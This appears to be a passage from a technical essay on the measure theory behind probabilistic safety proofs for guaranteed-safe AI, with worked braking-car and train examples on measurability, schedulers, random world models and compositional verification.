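A bumper that touches a wall and rebounds at once is a harder case for the simulator. The distance to the wall changes continuously, but the harmful set, "distance 0", is closed, and the bumper may be in it for only an instant. The contact still has a probability, because over a closed, bounded period a continuous distance reaches 0 exactly when its values at rational times come arbitrarily close to 0, and there are only countably many rational times. A simulator that tests for distance 0 at fixed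 steps can easily miss the contact, so it should test whether the distance is below a small positive threshold instead.

Ikeda, Yamagata and Kihara (2023), in *On the Metric Temporal Logic for Continuous Stochastic Processes*, proved a much more general result. Metric temporal logic puts time limits on words such as "until", as in "the warning light stays on until the car stops, within five seconds". Several earlier papers had worked with the probabilities of such formulas without proving that they exist. Ikeda and colleagues showed that every formula defines an event under two conditions:

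- The probability space is complete, which means that every subset of an event with probability zero is also an event.
- The process is jointly measurable, which means that its value is a measurable function of the outcome and the time together.

On a complete probability space, a process is jointly measurable if it is measurable at each time and its paths are either almost surely right-continuous or almost surely left-continuous. The first spike process is jointly measurable even though its paths are neither, because the pairs (U, t) with t = U form a closed set, the diagonal of a square. So joint measurability guarantees that harm has a probability, but not that a simulator can find it.

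Simulating on a time grid can also give the wrong probability when paths are continuous. Ikeda and colleagues constructed a formula about Brownian motion, a continuous random path with normally distributed increments. Apart from cases with probability zero, the formula is true exactly when the path first reaches 1 between times 8 and 9, which has a probability of about 1.5%. The formula nests "always" and "possibly" so that an inner statement becomes true at a single isolated instant, five time units before the path first reaches 1, and an outer statement requires such an instant. On a grid with two or more points per time unit, the inner statement is true at two neighbouring points instead, so the outer statement fails on every path and the formula has probability 0, however fine the grid is. If the formula described harm and the tolerated risk were one in a thousand, even a perfect simulation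 on the grid would lead us to approve a system with about 15 times that risk.

Ikeda and colleagues also show that, for a class of one-dimensional stochastic differential equations, the grid probabilities converge to the true ones if the formula contains no "until" and no nested temporal operators. Many basic safety requirements, such as "the car stays in its lane for the next minute", have this form. It is still unknown whether a counterexample exists in which all the time intervals are closed.

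### When the AI could have done better

In their Appendix A, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a definition of harm that uses a causal model, a set of equations that determine both what happens and what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility, the utility expected in the given situation. Choosing x causes harm if the actual outcome has a utility below the default and some alternative x′ would have led to an outcome with higher utility. They call this a starting point and note that the full definition of causation is more complicated.

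Let w stand for everything outside the AI's control, u for the utility and d for the default. The harmful set is

```
H = { w : u(w, x) < d  and  u(w, x′) > u(w, x) for some x′ }
```

For the braking car, w is the deceleration and x is the distance from the obstacle at which it starts to brake. Suppose that x is 10 m and that the car could have chosen any distance from 10 to 12 m. Stopping in time has utility 1, a collision has utility 0, and the default is 1/2. The car collides if the deceleration is below 5. Braking at 12 m would have prevented the collision if the deceleration was at least 50/12, or about 4.17. So late braking causes harm for decelerations between 4.17 and 5, which has probability 5/24, or about 21%. The other collisions, with a probability of about 4%, don't count as harm because no allowed alternative would have prevented them. If the alternatives extend to 12.5 m, every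 collision counts as harm and the probability of harm is 1/4. H is measurable here because it is an interval, but its probability depends on which alternatives are allowed.

If there are finitely many alternatives and the utilities are measurable, H is a finite union of events. With a continuous range of alternatives, the union is uncountable. But if the utility depends continuously on x′, a countable union is enough, because any alternative better than x has rational alternatives close to it that are also better.

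Without assuming continuity, we can picture the pairs (w, x′) in which x′ beats x as a region in a plane. The values of w for which a better alternative exists are the region's projection, or shadow, on the w axis. In 1905 Henri Lebesgue claimed that the shadow of a Borel set is always Borel, but about a decade later Mikhail Suslin found that this is false. Almost Sure's *Analytic Sets* (2018) traces the mistake to the assumption that the shadows of a shrinking sequence of sets shrink to the shadow of the sets' intersection. The sets of all points above height n, for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on, are a counterexample. Each set's shadow is the whole axis, but no point lies above every height, so the intersection is empty and so is its shadow.

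The shadow does still have a probability. Assume that the utility is a measurable function of w and x′ together and that the alternatives come from the real line or another Polish space, a broad class that includes the usual spaces of vectors and continuous paths. PlanetMath's *measurable projection theorem* states that the projection is then universally measurable. This means that for every probability measure P there are two events L and M, both in the original sigma-algebra, with

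```
L ⊆ H ⊆ M    and    P(L) = P(M)
```

The probability of H is this common value. A developer who re-estimates the distribution of road friction gets a new P, and perhaps new sets L and M, but doesn't have to prove again that H has a probability. But the theorem gives no method for finding L or M. To bound the risk, a verifier still has to find an event that contains H and show that the event's probability is small.

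Ikeda and colleagues also use a projection theorem in their proof. If each outcome is paired with every time in an interval at which harm occurs in it, the projection of those pairs is the set of outcomes in which harm occurs during the interval. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a plan for machine-checked proofs in the proof assistant Lean, has another example from machine-learning theory. It considers the event that some setting of a model's parameters has clearly different error rates on two samples. It treats this event as a projection and uses a theorem by Gustave Choquet to show that the event differs from a Borel set only by a set of probability zero.

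The projection theorem doesn't always cover specifications that alternate "some" and "every", such as "some manoeuvre would have been better whatever the other driver did" when both drivers have a continuous range of choices. The usual axioms of set theory don't settle whether every set of this form is measurable. Finite lists of manoeuvres and replies avoid the problem, as does enough continuity. Schedulers, the rules that resolve the choices a model leaves open, raise a related problem because they must also be measurable.

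### When measurability needs its own proof

For a discrete-time specification in one of the standard temporal logics, the developer only has to check that the atomic predicates are measurable, because one theorem then covers every formula. When the specification ranges over a continuum of instants or alternatives, someone has to prove that the model's paths or utilities are regular enough for measurability to hold. The easiest way is usually to show that it is enough to consider rational times or alternatives.

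A proof assistant may not check that the harmful set is an event. Isabelle's standard library assigns measure 0 to any set that isn't an event, so a user could prove in Isabelle that the "measure" of harm is 0 for the process whose spike occurs only if U is in V. A certificate in Isabelle therefore needs a separate proof that the harmful set is an event. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, instead gives every set its outer measure, the smallest probability of any event that contains it, so an upper bound in Mathlib is meaningful even for a set that isn't an event.

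The same idea lets a verifier avoid many measurability questions. If H lies inside an event with probability at most p, then the system is safe on an event with probability at least 1 − p, whether or not H has a probability. For the braking car, the verifier could ignore the alternatives and bound the probability of any collision, which gives 1/4 instead of 5/24. This is good enough if the tolerated risk is 0.3, but if it is 0.22, the verifier has to consider the alternatives.

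## What must be measurable when the model leaves choices open or is itself uncertain?

In the examples so far, chance settled everything outside the car's control. If the modeller instead leaves human decisions open, the proof must cover every possible behaviour. A rule for settling the open choices is called a scheduler, and the verifier looks for the one that gives the highest probability of harm.

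Suppose that when a pedestrian reaches a crossing, the distance G to the nearest car is uniform between 0 and 40 m, and the car needs 10 m to stop. The pedestrian sees G and either waits or steps out. The probability of a collision is 1/4 if they step out whenever G is below 10, and 1/8 if they step out only when G is between 5 and 10. If they instead step out exactly when G is below 10 and G/10 belongs to V, the set without a length, the rule settles every choice but the collision has no probability. Even then, 1/4 is still a useful upper bound, because every collision requires G to be below 10.

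### Policies and models in Definition B.1

Definition B.1 allows the same kind of rule as a policy for the AI, because it admits every function of the right type. If observations are real numbers, the set Π of all policies includes "accelerate if the reading is in V, otherwise brake".

The set M of all world models has the same problem. *Measurability and Safety Verification for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Fränzle, Hahn and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which the system first moves to a uniformly random point between 0 and 1. If the point is in a non-measurable set V, the system then moves to an unsafe state, and otherwise it stays put. The model leaves no choices open, yet the probability of reaching the unsafe state doesn't exist. The problem disappears if the first move has only finitely many possible targets. With three equally likely points, two of them in V, the probability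 is 2/3.

On continuous spaces, "the probability of harm" therefore has no value for some pairs of policy and model, so it isn't a specification in the sense of Definition B.1. The obvious fix is to admit only policies and models that are kernels. This excludes no policy the AI could run, because any policy that a computer can run is measurable. For people and other open choices, a proof then covers only measurable behaviours, and this restriction has to be explicit in the proof.

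### Hybrid systems with open choices

Fränzle and colleagues use stochastic hybrid automata, which combine continuous motion, sudden switches, chance and open choices. A state consists of one of finitely many modes, such as "cruising" or "braking", and a list of real variables. Within a mode, the variables follow differential equations without random noise. Finitely many commands let the system jump when a condition holds. Some commands select a branch at random from finitely many, with fixed probabilities, and a branch may let the scheduler pick any value in a range. Others draw the new state from a continuous distribution. The scheduler also decides how long to wait and which available command to use.

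Write Steps(s) for the set of distributions over the next state that the scheduler can choose from in state s. The worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is then

```
R₀(s)   = 1 if s is unsafe, otherwise 0
Rₙ₊₁(s) = 1 if s is unsafe,
          otherwise the supremum of ∫ Rₙ dμ over all μ in Steps(s)
```

The supremum is the smallest number that none of these integrals exceeds. As n grows, Rₙ(s) rises towards the worst-case probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

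The integrals exist only if every Rₙ is measurable. Fränzle and colleagues therefore require that the unsafe states and the conditions of the commands be events, and that the continuous draws be kernels. For the open choices, they also require that, for every measurable set Φ of distributions, the states in which the scheduler can choose a member of Φ form an event. For a safe state s and a number q, Rₙ₊₁(s) is above q exactly when Steps(s) contains a distribution for which the integral of Rₙ is above q. This last requirement makes the set of such states an event, so Rₙ₊₁ is measurable if Rₙ is.

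A whole automaton provably satisfies this condition if its parts satisfy similar ones. For continuous motion, the states from which the system can flow into any given Borel set must also form a Borel set.

This requirement is too strong if read literally. In one mode of the paper's introductory example, x₁ stays constant and x₂ grows at rate 1 for as long as the scheduler chooses. Let A be a Borel set of points with x₂ between 0 and 1. Starting from x₂ = 0, the system can enter A exactly when x₁ is in the projection of A onto the x₁ axis. Suslin showed that this projection need not be Borel. The requirement therefore fails for an ordinary system, though only because of sets A that no engineer would use. The unsafe sets in the case studies are simple ranges, which don't cause this problem.

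#### Reducing the system to finitely many states

A computer can't evaluate the recursion at uncountably many states, so Fränzle and colleagues replace the system with a finite one that is at least as dangerous. They start with the continuous draws. For each draw, they split the possible results into sets A₁ to Aₖ with known probabilities, and let the scheduler choose the exact point within each set. This can only raise the worst case, because for any measurable f with values between 0 and 1

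```
∫ f dμ  =  ∑ᵢ ∫_Aᵢ f dμ  ≤  ∑ᵢ μ(Aᵢ) · sup f on Aᵢ
```

The new system has only finite branching, so its probabilities exist without any measurability conditions. The tool PHAVer then ignores the probabilities and groups the reachable states into finitely many regions, including unreachable states where necessary. Finally, the researchers' own tool, ProHVer, restores the probabilities and computes the highest probability of harm in the resulting finite model. Zhang, She and colleagues (2012) describe this method in *Safety Verification for Probabilistic Hybrid Systems* and note that any improvement in the non-probabilistic tools also improves the method.

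The bound can be loose. In the introductory example, the scheduler waits for a time t, then the system draws x₁ from a normal distribution with mean t and standard deviation 1, and harm occurs if x₁ is between 0 and 0.5. Harm is most likely at t = 0.25, where its probability is 0.197. Fränzle and colleagues replace the distribution with five slightly overlapping intervals of probability 0.2 each. They report a worst case of 0.4, because at t = 0.2 two of the intervals reach the harmful range. But at t = 0.25 a third interval touches the edge of that range, so the worst case in the finite version is 0.6. Using more intervals would lower this bound.

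#### What the case studies bound

In one case study, a water tank's controller reads the level with a normally distributed error. The researchers computed an upper bound on the probability that the level leaves the range from 1 to 12 litres within a minute. Splitting the error more finely lowered the bound from 48% to 13% but roughly doubled the number of abstract states, to 17,436. In a study of room temperature over eight seconds, the bound was an uninformative 100% until they narrowed the temperature intervals to half a degree, which lowered it to 49%.

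The train study has a human driver. A leading train accelerates and brakes however its driver likes within physical limits, and a control system has to stop the following train from hitting it. Every eight seconds the system measures the leader's position with a normally distributed error and sends the follower a new limit, which gets lost 10% of the time. The bounds on a crash within 100 seconds depend heavily on where the researchers split the error into two parts:

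| Standard deviation of the error | Split at about 90 m | Split at about 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 15 m | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0046 |
| 20 m | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.065 |

A short calculation reproduces these numbers. Each bound equals the probability that at least one of the twelve measurements taken in 100 seconds overestimates the leader's position by more than the split and reaches the follower. So the tool in effect proved that no driver behaviour leads to a crash unless such a measurement gets through, and it counted every case where one does as a crash. Losing more messages lowers the bound because fewer bad measurements reach the follower.

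Both columns are valid bounds for the model. But the figure of 10⁻¹⁸ relies on the normal distribution being accurate nine standard deviations from the mean, and a 90 m error in a real sensor is far more likely to come from a fault than from normally distributed noise. The researchers also split the distributions by hand, so that step belongs to the trusted base.

### Does the restriction change the worst case?

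A proof that covers only measurable schedulers might miss a more harmful one. The recursion for Rₙ takes the worst choice separately in each state, without using a scheduler. A measurable scheduler may be unable to make all of those choices.

This example is adapted from Bertsekas (2012), *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming*. The state is a number x between 0 and 1, the pedestrian chooses a number u between 0 and 1, and a collision occurs if (x, u) is in a Borel set B whose projection H onto the x axis isn't Borel. The worst-case probability of a collision is 1 for x in H and 0 otherwise. Suppose a Borel measurable scheduler φ caused a collision from every x in H. Then H would be the set of all x for which (x, φ(x)) is in B, which is Borel because φ and B are. But H isn't Borel, so every Borel scheduler fails to cause a collision from some state where one was possible.

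Shreve and Bertsekas (1978), in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control*, credit David Blackwell with an early example of this kind, in which no Borel policy is nearly optimal from every starting state. For any single x in H, though, a scheduler that always chooses a suitable u works, and it is Borel because it is constant. Ralph Strauch proved that, for a given distribution of starting states, some Borel policy is within any chosen ε of the optimum from almost every starting state. So if the starting distribution is fixed and every choice is always available, restricting schedulers to Borel ones doesn't change the worst-case probability. But there may be no single Borel scheduler that is worst for every starting distribution, and Shreve and Bertsekas point out that the distribution is often unknown or changes when a system runs repeatedly.

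More seriously, a model that limits the available choices may have no Borel scheduler at all, as *On Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces and an Average Cost Criterion* (2019) notes. Blackwell showed in 1968 that a Borel set of permitted pairs (x, u) can include at least one pair for every x even though no Borel function maps every x to a permitted u. The statement "every Borel scheduler causes harm with probability 0" would be true of any model with no Borel schedulers, however dangerous the model was.

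#### Universally measurable schedulers

Shreve and Bertsekas solve both problems by also admitting universally measurable schedulers. For these, the inputs that lead to any given event form a universally measurable set, so the probability of harm still exists. An earlier proposal used a smaller class, the analytically measurable schedulers, but composing two of them can produce a function outside the class. Composing universally measurable functions always produces another universally measurable function, which matters because each step of a run uses the result of the previous one.

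The main tool is a selection theorem. A set is analytic if it is a projection of a Borel set. Suppose that for every c, the pairs (x, u) with a probability of harm above c form an analytic set. Then for every ε > 0, some universally measurable scheduler comes within ε of the worst case from every state, and attains the worst case at every state where some choice does. In the example, this scheduler causes a collision from every x in H.

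The theorem also corrects the requirement on hybrid systems. The pairs (s, μ) with μ in Steps(s) need only form an analytic set, because taking the supremum and integrating then always produce universally measurable functions. This condition allows systems that can wait for a freely chosen time.

Even a scheduler outside this class can't cause more harm than the worst case over finitely many steps. Shreve and Bertsekas also develop a theory based on outer integrals, which exist for every function. The outer integral of a function f is the smallest integral of any measurable function that is at least f everywhere. Since Rₙ is measurable and at least as large as the harm under any scheduler, the outer integral of that harm is at most the integral of Rₙ. Bertsekas warns that outer integrals have drawbacks. For example, the outer probabilities of V and its complement add up to more than 1, but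 this doesn't invalidate an upper bound on harm.

The issue doesn't come up if every distribution is concentrated on countably many points. With enough continuity and compactness, some optimal policy is Borel.

The usual axioms of set theory may not be enough if the developer also wants to find the AI policy with the smallest worst case. This problem alternates between a minimum over policies and a maximum over schedulers. *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control* (2022) proves that nearly optimal policies exist for a class of such problems, but assumes an additional axiom, analytic determinacy. A verifier that checks a given policy doesn't need this axiom, because only the scheduler's choices are open.

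### Distributions over models

A developer may also be unsure which model is right and give each candidate a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues' informal definition of GS AI allows distributions over world models and over specifications, but Definition B.1 takes a single model and a single specification.

For example, suppose the error of the train's position sensor has a standard deviation of 10 m with probability 0.9 and 20 m with probability 0.1. With the split at 90 m, the probability-weighted average of the two crash bounds is about 4 in a million. This average meets a limit of 10 in a million, but the bound for the 20 m case is 37 in a million and does not. The specification must therefore state whether the limit applies to the average over models or to each plausible model separately.

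The average risk over two candidate models is just a sum, but averaging over a continuous range of models requires the risk to be a measurable function of the model, so we need a sigma-algebra on the set of models. Models are functions, and sets of functions can be too large to have a suitable sigma-algebra.

Suppose that f is an unknown function from a car's speed to its stopping distance. A program that draws f at random has to apply it to a speed r, which may be random too. Robert Aumann's 1961 theorem, as *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) states it, is that if f can be any measurable function from the real numbers to the real numbers, the map from (f, r) to f(r) is not measurable, whichever sigma-algebra of events we choose for the functions. Even counting every set of functions as an event doesn't help. An event about f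 and r together has to be built from countably many rectangles (a condition on f combined with a condition on r), which limits how complicated its slices (the sets of r we get by fixing f) can be. The slices of the set "f(r) = 1" include every Borel set, and no single limit on complexity holds for all Borel sets.

### Random functions in quasi-Borel spaces

Heunen and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from random variables instead of events. A quasi-Borel space is a set X together with a collection of functions from the real numbers to X, which we can think of as the permitted ways to turn a random seed into an element of X. The collection must satisfy three conditions:

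- It contains every constant function.
- If we first transform the seed by a measurable function and then apply a permitted function, the result is permitted.
- If we split the real line into countably many Borel sets and use a different permitted function on each, the result is permitted.

A probability measure on X is then a pair (α, μ), where μ is an ordinary distribution of the seed and α is a permitted function. We sample from it by drawing a seed from μ and applying α.

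If X is a set of functions, α turns each seed into a function. It is permitted if α(seed)(r) depends measurably on the seed and r together, when r and the result are real numbers. Applying a random function to a random input is therefore allowed by construction. The average risk over random models becomes an ordinary integral over seeds:

```
∫ risk d(α, μ)  =  ∫ risk(α(seed)) dμ(seed)
```

Heunen and colleagues illustrate this with a program that draws a slope and an intercept from normal distributions, forms the corresponding line and conditions it on five data points. The result is a distribution over functions. This distribution is also a probability measure in their sense, because one real seed can encode both the slope and the intercept.

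*Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) explains that quasi-Borel probability is the same as ordinary probability on standard Borel spaces, such as the real numbers and finite sets. So if the program returns "crash" or "no crash", the probabilities of those results have their usual meaning, even if the program used random functions to compute them.

Some natural questions about a random function still don't define events. In a quasi-Borel space, a set is an event only if, for every permitted α, the seeds that α maps into it form a Borel set. The seeds that produce a braking function exceeding 100 m at some speed form a projection of a Borel set. This projection is universally measurable but need not be Borel, so the verifier has to use the larger class of universally measurable sets.

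Programmers already use this approach. Staton presents LazyPPL, a probabilistic programming library based on quasi-Borel spaces. Its seed is an infinite tree of independent uniform random numbers, and the computer generates only the parts it needs. The examples include random curves and program synthesis, where the unknown is itself a program. One open challenge he lists is running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard method for sampling from a posterior, on this infinite-dimensional space.

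### Finitely many parameters

A developer can often avoid random functions by describing the models with a few real numbers θ. The distribution over models is then a distribution over θ, and the average risk is an ordinary integral. The only new requirement is that the model's transition probabilities depend measurably on θ, the state and the action together. The straight-line example already has this form, with two parameters. The same method works for specifications. For example, if the developer isn't sure at what impact speed a collision counts as harm, that speed can be a parameter.

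Existing tools also work well with parameters. Fränzle and colleagues computed the train abstraction once and reused it for all three sensor errors. They also used the tool PARAM to express the crash bound as a function of the sensor error and the probability of losing a message. *Model checking stochastic hybrid systems* (Hahn, 2012) extends the method to systems with unknown probabilities, so one analysis covers a whole family of systems. If the distribution over the parameters changes, the developer only has to average the same function over the new distribution.

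A distribution over a parametric family gives probability zero to every model outside the family, and no amount of data can change that. A car with constant deceleration has a stopping distance proportional to the square of its speed, so a distribution over straight lines rules out the correct curve. Adding parameters helps, and ordinary measure theory can handle even a countably infinite list of them, as well as random continuous functions on a bounded interval. If language models write the candidate models as program texts, there are only countably many texts, so a distribution over them is just a list of weights.

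Parameters are less convenient for operations that should work on any model. Suppose a developer writes a function that takes a driving model and returns the same model with fog added. In a quasi-Borel semantics, this function has one meaning for every model of the right type, including a random one. With parameters, the developer has to work out separately for each family how fog changes the parameters, and the foggy model may not belong to the family.

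## Can proofs about components be combined into a proof about the whole?

Adding fog to a driving model changes the sensor's readings but not how the brakes work, so a developer would like to redo the sensor proof and reuse the brake proof. The *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) from ARIA, a British research agency, records that participants in a 2024 workshop of its Safeguarded AI programme stressed the need for compositional specifications and proofs. Such reuse works best when the components only draw random values and leave no choices open.

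### Chaining kernels

Suppose that a kernel k turns an input x into a random y, and a kernel l turns y into a random z. Running k and then l gives another kernel:

```
(k then l)(x, A)  =  ∫ l(y, A) k(x, dy)
```

Here l(y, A) is the probability of the event A when l starts from y, and the integral averages this probability over the values of y that k returns. If there are finitely many values, this is matrix multiplication, as *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes.

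For example, split the braking car, 10 m from its obstacle, into three components:

- The sensor reports the distance with an error that is uniform between −1 and 1 m.
- The controller brakes fully if the reading is below 10.8 m, and gently otherwise.
- The brakes produce a deceleration that is uniform between 4 and 8 m/s² under full braking and between 2 and 6 m/s² under gentle braking.

As before, the car collides if the deceleration is below 5, which has probability 1/4 under full braking and 3/4 under gentle braking. The reading r has density 1/2 between 9 and 11, so

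```
P(collision)  =  ∫₉^10.8 ½ · ¼ dr  +  ∫_10.8^11 ½ · ¾ dr
              =  0.9 · ¼  +  0.1 · ¾  =  0.3
```

We can combine the controller with the brakes first, or the sensor with the controller, and get the same kernel. Upper bounds for the components are also enough to bound the total risk. If one team proves that the reading reaches 10.8 m with probability at most 0.1, and another proves that the two kinds of braking fail with probability at most 1/4 and 3/4, the total risk is at most 0.3. If fog then raises the first bound to 0.2, the proof about the brakes still holds and the total risk is at most 0.35.

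The value that one component passes to the next must include everything that later components depend on. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Two sensors that each miss one in 100 pedestrians would then both miss one in 10,000. But if every miss happens in fog, and both sensors fail in the same fog, they both miss one in 100. The proof can handle this by making fog an input to both sensors' kernels and averaging over the weather at the end.

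### Substitution, reordering and discarding

One of the three laws a modular proof uses is substitution, which lets an engineer replace a component with another that denotes the same kernel. Substitution holds because the semantics defines the meaning of the whole in terms of the meanings of its parts.

The two kernels have to agree at every input, though. Suppose one controller brakes fully only below 10.8 m, and another also does so at exactly 10.8 m. With the sensor above, they give the same collision probability because a reading of exactly 10.8 has probability zero. If a new sensor rounds its readings to the nearest 0.1 m, a reading of 10.8 has probability 0.05, and the collision probability becomes 31.25% for the first controller and 28.75% for the second.

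Reordering allows two independent draws to change places:

```
let x = t in let y = u in v   =   let y = u in let x = t in v
```

The law applies only when u doesn't use x and t doesn't use y. A program might draw the road's friction in its first line and use it only in its last, and reordering lets the proof move that draw next to the code for the brakes. Both sides of the law are double integrals, so the law amounts to swapping the order of integration.

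That swap isn't valid for every measure. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let y range over the same interval under the counting measure, which gives each point weight 1. The total weight of the pairs with x = y then depends on the order of integration. Integrating over y first gives 1, because each x has one matching y with weight 1, while integrating over x first gives 0, because for each y the matching x has probability zero.

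The swap is always valid for s-finite kernels, as *Compositional Active Inference I* (2021) notes, but the counting measure on an interval isn't s-finite. Chaining two s-finite kernels gives another s-finite kernel, and *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* relies on this fact. In *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels*, Vákár and Ong (2018) endorse Staton's argument that these kernels match exactly what first-order probabilistic programs (those that don't pass functions around as values) can express. Reordering is therefore valid even for programs that use `score`, and *The Geometry of Bayesian Programming* (2019) lists swapping samples and scores among the useful transformations that this semantics justifies.

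Discarding allows the proof to delete a draw whose result nobody uses:

```
let x = t in v   =   v
```

The left side equals v multiplied by the total weight of t, so the law holds exactly when that total is 1. A full driving model may simulate traffic three streets away, and discarding removes that traffic from a proof about one junction.

Scoring breaks this law. The statement `score(2)` returns nothing useful but doubles the weight of every run. This constant factor cancels when we divide by Z, but most observations multiply different runs by different factors. In the earlier example of the inspected car, no later line uses the result of `observe(b >= 4.5)`, yet deleting that line changes the collision probability from 1/7 to 1/4. A component that may run forever also breaks the law, since its total weight can be below 1.

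Normalising each component separately to restore the law can discard evidence. Suppose the road has a 50% chance of being wet, and the risk of a collision is 30% on a wet road and 10% on a dry one. The brake component includes a log of a skid, and the probability of a skid is 80% on a wet road and 20% on a dry one. Given the skid, the road is 80% likely to be wet, so the collision risk is 26%. If the component normalises its weights separately for each road condition, the probability of a wet road stays at 50% despite the skid, and the calculated risk is 20%. The developer should either normalise once at the end, or condition on all the data first and then build the rest of the model from components without scores.

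### How errors add up

Engineers often replace a component with one that is only approximately the same. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If two kernels are within 0.01 of each other in total variation distance for every input, replacing one with the other changes the probability of harm by at most 0.01. This is because the components before the replacement still deliver the same inputs, and the components after it turn each output into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The average of these probabilities can't change by more than the total variation distance.

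Suppose a new sensor gives a reading of 10.8 m or more with probability 0.11 instead of 0.1, and is otherwise the same. The distance between the two sensors' distributions is 0.01, and the risk of a collision rises from 0.3 to 0.305. The increase is only half the bound because gentle braking adds 1/2 to the risk, but the new risk exceeds a limit of 0.3.

If we replace n components one at a time, the bounds add, because total variation distance is a metric, as *Approximations in Probabilistic Programs* (2019) notes. They also add if one approximate component runs n times. But the condition is demanding. A noise-free sensor that always reads 1 cm too high has distance 1, the maximum, from a perfect one, since the two never give the same reading.

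If the error is ε = 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, the bounds add up to 1 and leave no guarantee. But Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ, still gives the 37% mentioned earlier.

Their formula multiplies the chances of staying right at each step, so it requires the chance of a new error to be at most ε given that the model has been right so far. An overall error rate of ε at each step isn't enough. Suppose exactly one of the 1,000 steps goes wrong, and each step is equally likely to be that one. Every step then has an error probability of 0.001, but the chance of a run without errors is 0%.

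A total variation bound that holds for every input does justify the formula. We can then pair up the runs of the two models so that a pair that has agreed so far also agrees at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. If the proof shows that harm has probability at most p in the model, its probability in the real world over n steps is at most p + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For short horizons, this is almost the same as adding the errors from each step. With ε = 0.001 and ten steps, the error term in this bound is 0.00996, and the sum of the errors is 0.01.

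Over long horizons, both rules require extremely accurate models. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. To keep the error term below 1% for that hour, ε must be below about 2.8 in ten million. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing would take about 11 million independent trials without an error.

Some errors don't accumulate like this. If the model is wrong about the brake pads, it is wrong for the whole trip, so the developer can count that possibility once, as an uncertain parameter. Other errors can shrink over time. If a heating system halves any existing discrepancy at each step, the error in the distribution of the current temperature never exceeds ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + …, which is 2ε. This helps with a specification about the current temperature, but not with "the car has never crashed", which stays false after any crash.

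### Proving a bound on a coarser model

A coarse model that errs only on the dangerous side needs no error term. Dalrymple and colleagues put world models that are "sound abstractions" of physical laws near the top of their scale of safety, and define the term in a footnote. Let f be the detailed model, which maps each state to a distribution over the next state, and let g do the same for the coarse states. Let a map each detailed state to the coarse states that describe it. The condition is

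```
f ∘ a  ⪯  a ∘ g
```

The types match only if we read ∘ from left to right. Under that reading, moving in the detailed model and then abstracting must be covered by abstracting and then moving in the coarse model. The footnote doesn't define ⪯, so the exact meaning of "covered" is unclear.

In the simplest case, each detailed state has one coarse state and ⪯ means equality. The coarse model then gives the exact probability of every event about coarse states. But this is rarely possible. For example, if a car has a 3% chance of crashing at the next step when its gap is 5 m and a 1% chance when its gap is 9 m, no single probability is right for a coarse state "near" that includes both.

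A more useful choice is to let ⪯ mean "at most as dangerous as". For example, take this coarse model, in which a crashed car stays crashed:

```
from far:    far 0.9    near 0.1     crashed 0
from near:   far 0.5    near 0.47    crashed 0.03
```

The developer has to check two conditions. First, from every detailed state, the probability of being crashed after the next step, and the probability of being either near or crashed, must be no higher than from the corresponding coarse state. Second, in the coarse model, both probabilities must be at least as high from "near" as from "far". Without the second condition, the coarse model could overestimate the chance of moving to "near" and therefore underestimate the chance of a later crash. If both conditions hold, the coarse probability of a crash within n steps is an upper bound on the detailed one, for every n. From "near", the coarse probability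 of a crash within two steps is 0.03 + 0.47 · 0.03, so no detailed state that counts as near has a two-step risk above 4.41%.

The 4.41% figure is an upper bound, and the true risk may be much lower. If the tolerated risk is 3%, the developer can therefore split "near" into smaller ranges and try again.

Sound abstractions can also be stacked without adding errors. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine world models built in layers, much as scientists treat fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms, though they expect this to take an immense amount of computation. But the usual equations for fluids are approximations that can err in either direction, so a proof that uses them needs either an error term or a coarse model that allows a range of behaviour.

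### Model checking one component at a time

A model checker is a program that computes the probability of reaching a given state in a finite model. Standard tools such as PRISM and Storm normally build the whole model first, and run out of memory at around 100 million states. *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by solving each component separately. An MDP (Markov decision process) is a finite model with random transitions and open choices. A string diagram shows how the exits of some components connect to the entrances of others.

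For a component without open choices, the method stores a matrix of the probabilities of reaching each exit from each entrance. To connect two components, it multiplies their matrices. In the car example, the sensor and controller together have the exits "full" and "gentle", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Harm follows these exits with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, so the product is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.3, as before. If each pass through a loop reaches the target with probability p and returns to the start with probability q, the total probability of reaching the target is the infinite sum p + qp + q²p + …, which equals p/(1 − q).

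To handle expected costs, the method needs a larger summary that stores them along with the probability of reaching each exit, because the second component's cost counts only in runs that reach it.

With open choices, the method stores one such matrix for every scheduler that isn't clearly worse than another. The prototype solved a model with about 100 million states in 22 seconds, while PRISM did not finish in 20 minutes. On a model of packet transmission with 250,000 states, the prototype took 1 second and PRISM took 65. But the prototype also timed out when the researchers split the packet model into single states.

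Much of the gain comes from solving a repeated component only once. In one benchmark, treating identical components as two different kinds increased the time from 21 to 42 seconds. The researchers designed these benchmarks with many identical copies, so the gain would probably be smaller for a city where no two junctions are alike.

#### When the interface becomes too large

When a component leaves choices open, the worst scheduler for resolving them can depend on what happens after the component exits. Suppose scheduler A reaches the component's two exits with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, and scheduler B reaches them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. If harm follows the exits with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, B is worse, because it causes harm with probability 0.54 and A with probability 0.37. If harm follows them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, A is worse, with a probability of harm of 0.53 compared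 with 0.26 for B.

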